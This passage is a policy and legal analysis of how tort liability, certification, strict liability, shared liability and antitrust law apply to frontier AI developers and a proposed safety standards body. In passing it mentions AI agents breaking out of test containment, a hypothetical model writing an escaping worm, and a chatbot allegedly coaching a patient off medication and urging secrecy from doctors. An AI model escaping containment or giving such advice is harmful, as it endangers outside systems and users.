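Most such claims are for negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care and fell below the standard of care, the level of precaution that a court requires of a reasonable company. The victim must also show that this failure caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that frontier developers already owe a duty to take care, because everyone owes it to the people they foreseeably put at risk. Two years before the Hugging Face break-in, the paper described a hypothetical model that writes a computer worm during testing. The worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines, and the company may be liable for failing to prevent this.

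Judge Learned Hand set out a well-known formula for the standard of care in a 1947 case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. In the earlier example, an accident would do $50 billion of harm to outsiders. A $300 million precaution that cuts the risk by 1 percentage point prevents $500 million of expected harm, so a developer that left it out would be negligent. Juries never have such exact figures. They ask what a reasonable company would have done, and often look at what other companies do.

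Industry custom is strong evidence of what counts as reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. A radio forecast warned of strengthening winds, and other tugs took shelter. The two captains missed the forecast because the tugs' owner had not supplied radios and the captains' own sets did not work. Two barges sank in a gale off New Jersey.

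The trial judge thought that nearly every coastal tug carried a radio. Hand, who wrote the appeal court's opinion, found that only one tug company supplied them, but he still held the owner liable. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and in his view "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A developer therefore can't escape liability just by being as careless as its rivals.

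Medicine is the main exception. Most American courts have judged doctors by what their profession normally does, which in effect lets doctors set their own legal standard. If judges deferred to AI engineers in the same way, SAFA's standards would come close to being law, even if they were lax.

### What a finding would add to a lawsuit

Courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. A finding about a particular developer would be even stronger evidence. Suppose SAFA tells a developer in March that its test environments cannot contain its agents. The developer does nothing, and in June the agents break out and damage a hospital's computers. The developer would struggle to argue that the accident was unforeseeable. The hospital could also point out that engineers from rival companies, who face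 similar costs, thought the repair was worth making. If the jury decided that the developer had consciously ignored the danger, it might award punitive damages as well as compensation.

The finding would help less with causation. If the agents escaped by a route that SAFA had not identified, the developer could argue that the repair would have made no difference.

A favourable finding would also help a developer's defence but would not guarantee success. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury could still decide that SAFA's standard was too low and that a cheap safeguard would have prevented the accident. Courts have an important advantage over backstops that only enforce the industry's own decisions, because they also hear from the outsiders whom a lax standard failed to protect.

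The prospect of a lawsuit could make SAFA's members less candid. A plaintiff can usually demand relevant documents, so inspectors might soften their reports or deliver bad news by telephone. American states have dealt with the same problem in hospitals by passing laws that keep many records of doctors' reviews of one another out of malpractice cases. A reasonable compromise for AI would let plaintiffs see SAFA's final finding and the developer's response, but keep the inspectors' notes and discussions private.

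### When victims can sue the standards body

SAFA could also be liable to people it never dealt with. In August 1984 William Snyder received blood contaminated with HIV during heart surgery in New Jersey. No direct test for the virus was available, but blood banks could have used a hepatitis test to screen out many of the donors most likely to carry it. The American Association of Blood Banks, which set standards for the blood bank and inspected it, had opposed making such tests routine. A jury found the association negligent and assigned it 30 per cent of the responsibility.

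The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the association in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996). The association had sought responsibility for the safety of the blood supply and encouraged hospitals and regulators to rely on its standards, so it owed a duty to patients. Other courts have been more protective of standards bodies. In 2002 a federal appeals court refused to hold the National Fire Protection Association liable for a warehouse fire. That association published sprinkler standards but did not inspect or certify anyone, and companies were free to ignore its advice.

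SAFA would be closer to the blood banks' association if it judged individual models and told the public to trust its judgements. Backing from regulators and insurers would bring it closer still, because more people would depend on those judgements. The risk of a lawsuit would give SAFA a reason not to be lenient with its members, but a single large verdict could ruin a small non-profit. A developer that lost sales over a harsh finding might also sue, most likely under antitrust law. A legislature could reduce these risks by protecting findings made in good faith while leaving SAFA liable for gross negligence.

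### What liability is worth to a developer

In the base example, a precaution costs a developer $300 million and reduces its own expected losses by only $200 million. Suppose a court would also make the developer pay for all $50 billion of harm to outsiders if it were responsible for an accident. The precaution cuts the probability of that payment by 1 percentage point, which saves the developer another $500 million in expected losses. The total benefit is $700 million, so the developer takes the precaution. The incentive is stronger than when the five firms shared the outsiders' losses equally, because the developer at fault pays the full amount.

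The calculation changes if the developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot cover the damages a court could award and so is not fully deterred by them. If the victims could collect only $5 billion, the threat of damages would add only $50 million to the precaution's value. The precaution's total benefit to the developer would then be $250 million, and the developer would decline to take it.

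| Damages victims can collect | Total benefit of the precaution | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 million | No |
| $5 billion | $250 million | No |
| $10 billion | $300 million | Just |
| $20 billion | $400 million | Yes |
| $50 billion | $700 million | Yes |

Several frontier developers could now pay $10 billion in damages, so the risk that they couldn't pay a court award matters mainly in much larger disasters. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares a possible AI attack on infrastructure with Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage. A newcomer might be unable to pay for a far smaller accident. A high stock market value doesn't ensure that a developer could pay, because its shares would probably collapse after a catastrophe.

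The table assumes that victims always win and collect at once. If they have an even chance of winning, the saving on a $50 billion claim falls from $500 million to $250 million. If they also wait ten years for the money, and the developer discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year, the saving falls to about $96 million. The total benefit is then $296 million, and even a developer that could pay in full would decline. A court can offset some of the delay by adding interest to the award.

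Liability to outsiders also does little about the losses that developers impose on one another, because courts rarely compensate a company for sales it lost when a competitor's accident frightened customers. Even if a developer had to pay outsiders full damages, the $1.2 billion precaution described earlier would save it only $700 million, so it would still refuse to take the precaution.

### Certificates as evidence or as a shield

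A legislature can decide in advance how much a certificate counts in court. In 2026 Connecticut created a pilot scheme that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five independent verification organisations. Weil explains that their certification would help a company in court without entirely shielding it from liability. A careful developer could cite its certificate in its defence, but a victim could still argue that the verifier had missed an obvious danger.

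Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI in 2025, has proposed a stronger reward for developers that voluntarily meet a licensed private body's standards. They would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. California's SB 813 would have given similar protection to developers that met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session, but Weil expects similar proposals to return.

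There is a reasonable argument for a shield, especially for a developer that could pay only part of the damages. Suppose its risk of an accident is 3 per cent without the $300 million precaution and 2 per cent with it, it can pay only $5 billion, and it would have to pay whether or not it had been careful. The precaution alone saves it $250 million, as before, including $50 million in expected damages. If the precaution also earned it a complete shield, it would escape the whole 3 per cent chance of paying $5 billion, which would raise the saving in expected damages to $150 million. The total benefit would then be $350 million, so it would take the precaution.

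The shield's effect then depends on what the certifier requires. If a developer could get the shield without taking the precaution, the threat of damages would no longer be a reason to take it. Even a developer able to pay all $50 billion would save only $200 million by taking the precaution, so the shield would make it less careful than ordinary liability would. Hand was able to correct the mistake in the case of the tugs, but a court here could not, because the law would require it to accept the certificate. Victims would also receive nothing from a certified developer for any claim the shield covered.

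Connecticut's approach is safer while nobody knows how good the certifiers are. A liability shield would be easier to justify for narrow claims that the certifier can test reliably, such as whether a developer blocked a known type of attack. Even then, the shield should not protect a developer that withheld information from the certifier.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify. But judges seldom extend the rule to new activities, and they typically stop applying it once a dangerous product has left its maker's control.

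The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make a frontier developer strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did $1 billion or more of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. These totals could come from a single event or any 12-month period. The bill covers only general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm.

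If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect full damages from any of them, and the developers would then split the damages according to each one's contribution to the harm. A developer that released its model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving modified versions. It could not pass the cost on by contract to the businesses that use its models.

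Under strict liability, courts do not have to decide which precautions were reasonable, and victims do not have to prove carelessness using evidence that the developer controls. Strict liability also discourages excessive risk, not only carelessness. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution but still had a 2 per cent chance of causing a $50 billion accident would face expected damages of $1 billion, and might decide that the model was not worth releasing.

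A finding by SAFA would matter less in court under this rule, because a developer that caused a catastrophe would pay whether or not SAFA had approved its methods. It might matter more inside the company, since executives who expect the company to pay for an accident would want to know how likely one is.

However, it would not increase the amount a developer can pay. A developer able to pay only $5 billion would still save just $250 million by taking the precaution. Releasing weights raises a different problem, because the original developer might have to pay for changes it could neither see nor stop. The institute presumably regards this as a reason for caution before release, but the risk of having to pay could also persuade developers to stop releasing powerful open models altogether.

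### Would shared liability make rivals watch one another?

To address judgment-proofness, Friedman proposes making the rest of the industry pay the damages that a failed developer cannot. His model is the state guaranty associations through which American insurance companies cover claims against bankrupt insurers. He expects developers that share this liability to inspect one another, agree on audits and share safety tools. However, the nuclear industry's experience before Three Mile Island suggests that they may not do so.

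Suppose that one of the five developers in the base example causes the $50 billion accident and can pay only $5 billion. If the other four split the remainder equally, each owes $11.25 billion. The first developer's incentive has not changed, since the precaution still saves it only $250 million. But each rival would now save $312.5 million if the first developer took the precaution: $200 million of its own losses, as before, plus $112.5 million of shared liability.

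Suppose too that it would cost $250 million to inspect the developer thoroughly enough to make it take the precaution. Without shared liability, no rival would pay the full cost alone. With shared liability, any rival would gain by paying, but each would gain more if another paid, so they would be free-riding on inspection instead of on safety. If a body like SAFA charged the four of them $62.5 million each, all of them would be much better off. Shared liability therefore gives developers a stronger reason to fund a collective body, but it doesn't remove the need for one.

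The rivals also have to be able to pay the damages. If each could pay only $5 billion, the victims would receive only half of their damages. Each rival would save $250 million from the inspection, so a rival that paid for it alone would just break even.

The evidence from the guaranty associations themselves is discouraging. The economists Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith found in 1997 that shareholder-owned insurers moved into riskier investments after states set up these schemes, which suggests that the schemes did not make insurers watch one another effectively. But each of the many insurers had only a small stake in any one failure, and customers had less reason to check an insurer's finances once the scheme protected them. A handful of AI developers, each facing a bill of billions, would have more reason to watch one another.

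Friedman deals with moral hazard by making the developer at fault use up its own money before anyone else pays. He accepts that bankrupting a developer could be counterproductive if it was close to a safety breakthrough, or if a less scrupulous company might buy its assets. In such cases, the other companies could start paying sooner and treat the money as a loan. He adds that judgment-proof companies already leave the public to bear part of the losses they cause, so shared liability would at least move those losses to companies that can help reduce the risk.

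His way of dividing the bill is less convincing. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which regulators might estimate from its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. These measure a developer's size more than its care, so a developer that spent $300 million on containment would owe as much as before. SAFA's findings could improve the formula, for example by raising the share of any developer that had left a serious fault unrepaired.

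The shared liability begins only once a victim has won, so none of this matters if courts rarely find developers liable, as Friedman concedes.

### What plaintiffs allege against AI developers

Many people are bringing such cases, most of them against OpenAI. FlaglerLive's *Victim's Family Alleges in Lawsuit that FSU Shooter Was 'Co-Conspiring' with ChatGPT* describes a suit by the family of Tiru Chabba, one of two people killed in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The family claims that any thinking human would have known from the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT that he planned imminent violence, and that OpenAI rushed its product to market without properly assessing the danger. Cross (2026) reported in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* that at least one survivor has also sued.

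OpenAI denies that it owed the victims any such duty. It told the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a criminal's use of factual information should not make anyone else liable (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) sides with OpenAI because the chatbot seems to have given neutral answers to questions that did not obviously reveal a plan to kill. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November that OpenAI had again asked the judge to dismiss several of the suits after the plaintiffs amended them.

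The claims over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, rely more on what OpenAI knew. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people there. According to the province's complaint, OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account in June 2025, and its reviewers had recommended telling the authorities. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports that OpenAI's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold, and that the company closed the account but the shooter opened another. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

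State governments are mostly suing under consumer-protection law. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The complaints cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa's has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Florida had already sued in June, for claims including negligence and strict liability (*Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability*, The National Law Review, 2026).

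A deception case avoids some of the difficulties of an injury case, because the state can focus on what the company said and knew. A finding by SAFA would be useful evidence. If a developer advertised a model as safe after SAFA had told it otherwise, the state could argue that the advertisement was misleading without proving that the model had killed anyone in particular.

### What judges have decided

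An important early ruling on a developer's duty came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters, after her teenage son killed himself. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She wrote that by releasing the service, the defendants had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that they were in a position to control (quoted in Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

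At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided only that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty, not that the company had broken it. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the case settled before a ruling on the merits and that courts have not adopted a general duty for AI companies. No court appears to have decided yet what standard of care a frontier developer must meet.

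Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that most injury claims would probably fail if higher courts decide that the First Amendment protects such output. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls her reasoning on speech clearly wrong and denies that a court can separate defects in an app from the ideas it expresses. These objections are weaker against a claim that an AI agent broke into somebody's computers, since few people would call that an exchange of ideas.

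In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing features that addicted young users. The judge had ruled that social media platforms were not products, so the jury did not consider the product-liability claims, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. If courts treat chatbots the same way, plaintiffs will have to rely on negligence, where evidence about industry standards matters most.

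In August the California Supreme Court limited that duty in a case against the drug-maker Gilead. Patients claimed that the company had delayed a safer HIV drug to keep profiting from an older one. Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate* explains that the court held a company is not liable for failing to sell a safer alternative sooner if the drug it sold had no defect. A developer might use this decision against a claim that it should have finished a safer model earlier, but the decision would help less if the model it released was defective.

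Causation may be easier to prove in chatbot cases than in others, because the developer keeps records of the conversations. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge ordered the publication of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs, with narrow redactions, over OpenAI's objections (CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The ruling did not decide whether the company was negligent. By contrast, van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which company's model.

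Another weakness is that an injury claim can take years, and most viable claims settle without setting a precedent. Judges can act faster when someone asks them to prevent a specific harm. In April 2026 a woman who said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her sued OpenAI, and the following week a California judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Persuading a judge to stop the release of a whole model would be much harder, but a finding by SAFA that the model was dangerous would help.

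### When a company's own rules become evidence

One of the suits against OpenAI relies on rules the company published. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after coming off her seizure medication. Her parents claim that ChatGPT designed a 25-day plan to reduce her dose to zero and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. They point to OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The document made refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule, but users could override its guidance on medical advice. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

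OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said it had since withdrawn the model Wan used. No court has tested the family's claims. British Columbia uses the Model Spec in a similar way, citing its instruction to assume users have good intentions. The state attorneys general say OpenAI did not keep an old pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

Such arguments give companies another reason to publish vague rules or none at all. Some courts have tried to limit the problem. In 2002 the Indiana Supreme Court overturned a verdict against Walmart because the trial judge had let the jury treat the company's employee manual as a measure of ordinary care. The court did not want to penalise companies that hold themselves to more than the law requires.

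That principle protects a developer with unusually high standards, but it offers less protection to one whose published rules show that it considered a danger and chose a weak safeguard. It is probably right that the Wan family can use the Model Spec to show what OpenAI knew and could have done. A judge should still tell the jury that breaking a voluntary rule is not automatically negligent.

A SAFA standard would reduce the advantage a developer gains by staying silent, because a plaintiff could cite the standard whatever the developer had published. The plaintiff could even cite it against a developer that had never joined SAFA, since a court asks what a reasonable company would have done.

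## When antitrust law forbids joint enforcement

If SAFA finds that a developer's model is unsafe, its members could punish this free-rider by agreeing not to do business with it until it fixes the fault, but that agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, including many agreements between rivals to limit output or exclude a competitor. Google could stop renting computing power to a careless developer on its own, but it could not safely agree with OpenAI and Anthropic to cut that developer off.

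The Supreme Court considered a boycott of free-riders in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). The guild's members designed dresses, which other manufacturers copied and sold for less. Members refused to supply shops that stocked the copies. The guild sent shoppers to look for copies and fined members who broke the boycott. The Court held the scheme unlawful and said that competitors could not set up a private system of law enforcement, even if every state had banned copying.

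If an illegal agreement harms someone's business or property, they can sue for three times the loss. The Justice Department can also prosecute, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years, but the department normally brings criminal charges only for price-fixing, bid-rigging and similar schemes.

### Two ways of judging an agreement

Some agreements are illegal per se, or in themselves. Once a plaintiff proves that rivals fixed prices or agreed to restrict output solely to limit competition, the court does not ask why they did it or whether it did any harm. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that low pay led to poor representation. The Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal without deciding whether they were right.

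Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to benefits, such as a better product. The plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved the same benefits in a less restrictive way.

The law firm Holland & Knight says the choice between the two methods usually decides the case. It thinks a court would treat a promise to slow down together very differently from a joint investment in safety research that let each company set its own timetable. A court can also decline to condemn a restriction automatically if a legitimate joint project needs it. For example, several developers who tested their models together might defend an agreement not to release a model until its test was complete.

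### Three cases on industry bodies

The professional code at issue in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that people might die in badly designed buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. Congress had decided in favour of competition, so competitors could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

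This is a problem for AI developers, because the argument that a race leads them to neglect safety is almost the same as the engineers' argument. The Court did leave room for rules that make competition work better, and a common safety test might qualify because it would help customers compare models. But reducing cyberattacks on outsiders would not improve competition, so a court may give that benefit little weight, even though it is the externality that makes collective action most valuable.

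*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a boiler code that the society wrote and many states had made law. Hydrolevel had invented a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of McDonnell & Miller, the leading manufacturer of such devices, sat on the committee that interpreted this part of the code. He helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's. The committee's chairman, who worked for Hartford Steam Boiler, wrote a reply implying that they were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then showed the reply to customers.

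The Supreme Court held the society liable even though it had not approved the scheme or gained anything from it. The Court's reasons were that the volunteers had used the authority the society gave them, and that the threat of damages would encourage the society to supervise them. SAFA would face the same risk if it let a rival's engineer write a finding.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change at its annual meeting, where it failed by 394 votes to 390. Although the steel companies had technically followed the association's rules, a jury awarded a maker of plastic pipe $3.8 million, before trebling. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against Allied Tube. It accepted that private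 standards can benefit consumers, but only if the process keeps companies with an economic interest from biasing the result.

### What a lawful procedure needs

These cases, and two others on how industry bodies treat outsiders, suggest how SAFA could make a finding that would survive a lawsuit:

- It would publish its tests in advance and apply them to members and non-members alike.
- People who work for a competitor, or own shares in one, would not decide whether a model passed.
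- No company or group of companies could control the vote on a standard.
- The developer would see the evidence, have a chance to answer it, receive written reasons and be able to appeal. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against an exchange that had made its members cut off two dealers' telephone links without explanation.
- Each member would decide independently how to respond to the finding.

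The rule against using competitors' employees excludes people who may understand the model best. They could still help design the tests and leave the verdict to others. Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. The American Conservative points out that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of Open Philanthropy works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR does not take money from AI companies, but a developer that failed its test would raise the connection.

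The requirement that members respond independently matters even more. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a manufacturer complained that the oil industry's trade association had been slow to certify its new pumping rod. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the association had only given or withheld an opinion, which buyers remained free to ignore. An industry body is therefore safest under antitrust law when it cannot enforce its judgements, but that is also when free-riding is most likely to defeat it. This is another argument for outside backstops, since a regulator, an independent insurer or a court can respond to SAFA's finding without any agreement between competitors.

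A mutual insurer owned by developers is more exposed to antitrust claims, because a court might treat its refusal to cover a newcomer as a boycott by rivals. Federal law exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust law where states regulate it, but the exemption does not apply to boycotts.

### Which activities are riskiest

The table ranks four things that AI developers might do together.

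| Activity | Antitrust risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident data | Low | Including release dates, prices or business plans |
| Running common tests | Low to moderate | Favouring one company's technical methods |
| Making a joint finding against one model | Moderate | Letting rivals decide it, or agreeing to act on it together |
| Agreeing to slow down | High | Having no joint project that needs the delay |

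Sharing incident data has the clearest precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break it. A legal analysis on Mondaq extends this reasoning to vulnerabilities in AI models, malicious uses and ways to defend against them. It warns that discussing models' capabilities, release timing and investment in training is legally riskier. A test report on an unreleased model could contain all three, so an independent tester should hold the details and give rivals only what they need to protect themselves.

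Refusing to share warnings with members who never contribute also carries some antitrust risk. In a 1985 case about a buying cooperative for stationery shops, the Supreme Court held that expelling a member was not automatically illegal. But the Court suggested that the answer might be different if the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. SAFA's founders do have market power, and warnings about attacks could become essential.

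*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, shows how much the legal risk of a slowdown depends on how developers arrange it. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work. Other developers would hear about the failure and pause related work, and all of them would resume once they had adequate safeguards. In one version, each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure, which is fairly safe legally if each decides alone. In another, developers agree in advance to pause, which looks like a restriction of output. In a third, they agree to pause if a common auditor fails any of their models, which raises the same problem. If the law requires them to pause, they don't need a private agreement.

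Amodei's embedded evaluators are also fairly safe. Holland & Knight note that a company can admit them without coordinating with anyone.

### The argument over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government should mediate between developers or at least allow them to talk, and would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Two days later, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. On 15 September, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He did not think the companies needed a waiver to talk about it, The Indian Express reports.

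OpenAI and Amodei disagree less than it seems. OpenAI is probably right that existing law lets developers discuss safety, but Amodei also wants agreed limits on progress, which would go well beyond discussion.

Antitrust officials from both parties were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought they were seeking barriers to entry to protect them from challengers, though he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same period, said that companies did not need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that antitrust law did not prohibit legitimate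 work on safety.

Khan and Kanter are right that any developer may lawfully be careful by itself, but that does not remove the incentive to free-ride.

The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that the department was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance to cover AI. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would permit much more than a waiver for conversations.

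### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their products, which made subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying customers across the country, and they seek treble damages and an order to stop the alleged coordination.

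*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' supportive replies on the same day as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

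The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", and *Professional Engineers* supports them on that point. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) explains that they do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

The plaintiffs will have difficulty proving an agreement. Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about the need to pace frontier development and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. He did not promise to delay a particular model or limit training. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required antitrust plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and support for a general goal may not be enough. The plaintiffs also sued only six days after the essay, which left little time for anyone's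 subscription to lose value. Anthropic and Google have released new models since then.

By early December there was no public report of a ruling. The case looks weak on the facts so far, but it would become much stronger if the companies agreed on dates or limits. Suppose such an agreement made 20 million subscriptions worth $1 a month less for a year. Damages would be $240 million, trebled to $720 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies. A 10 per cent chance of paying the whole award has an expected cost of $72 million. In the earlier example, each of five developers gained $700 million when all five took the precaution, so cooperation would still be profitable despite a risk of this size. The risk could still frighten a company's lawyers, particularly if they also feared prosecution.

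### Are the largest developers forming a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called Amodei's plan the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape regulation. He objected to rules written by "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), an opinion article in Il Foglio, describes the proposal as a sort of cartel of the largest American developers. It argues that a safeguard Anthropic adopts voluntarily becomes a competitive advantage once the government imposes it on everyone else.

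Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Fixed costs hurt small companies most. An assessment costing $50 million a year would take about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, judging by its sales in the first half of 2026, but 10 per cent of the revenue of a company with annual sales of $500 million.

OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports that in December David Sacks made the more specific accusation that Anthropic was lobbying to regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what frontier models now use. He argued that a start-up that adapted an open model of that size would presumably have to comply with all the rules.

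The policy framework that Anthropic published in June also uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but it applies only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Sacks's start-up would be exempt if the bill kept those conditions. If Anthropic's lobbyists have dropped them, his objection is a good one.

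Amodei's wish to bind his competitors is weak evidence of bad faith, because a company trying to form a cartel and an honest company in a prisoner's dilemma would both want everyone to follow the same rules. The details of a proposal are better evidence. A rule that exempts small developers, covers its own sponsors and leaves the verdict to independent people would be of little use to a cartel. Gomez's objection to the drafting process would still stand, because companies that wrote the tests could favour their own methods without openly excluding anyone.

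### Comparing the remedies

Developers could ask for several kinds of legal protection, which differ most in whether they stop private lawsuits and whether they could cover an agreement to slow down.

| Remedy | Protection from private suits | Could it cover an agreed slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | None beyond the ordinary defences | Probably not |
| Agency review letter | None, though it may persuade a judge | Unlikely |
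| Research-venture statute | Limits damages | No |
| Statutory exemption | Full, for the activities it lists | Yes, if Congress chose |
| Decision by a government body | Strong | Yes |

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This is probably true of sharing incident data and running common tests. But informal encouragement from officials offers little protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal employees had known of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court said that tacit approval gave them no immunity. The White House told AI developers to reach agreement within the industry, but that did not make every agreement lawful.

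A review letter would reduce the uncertainty at little expense. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Neither kind of advice binds private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. The process can be quick. In 2020 both agencies promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days. SAFA's founders should ask for a letter on its testing and appeals procedures before SAFA judges its first model.

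The research-venture statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their venture can limit their liability to actual damages, which would cut a $720 million award to $240 million. In 2004, Congress extended the Act to bodies that develop standards through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal. The extension also covers testing against those standards, but it protects only the body, not the companies that take part. The Act also excludes most agreements about how members market their products, so a joint release date would not qualify.

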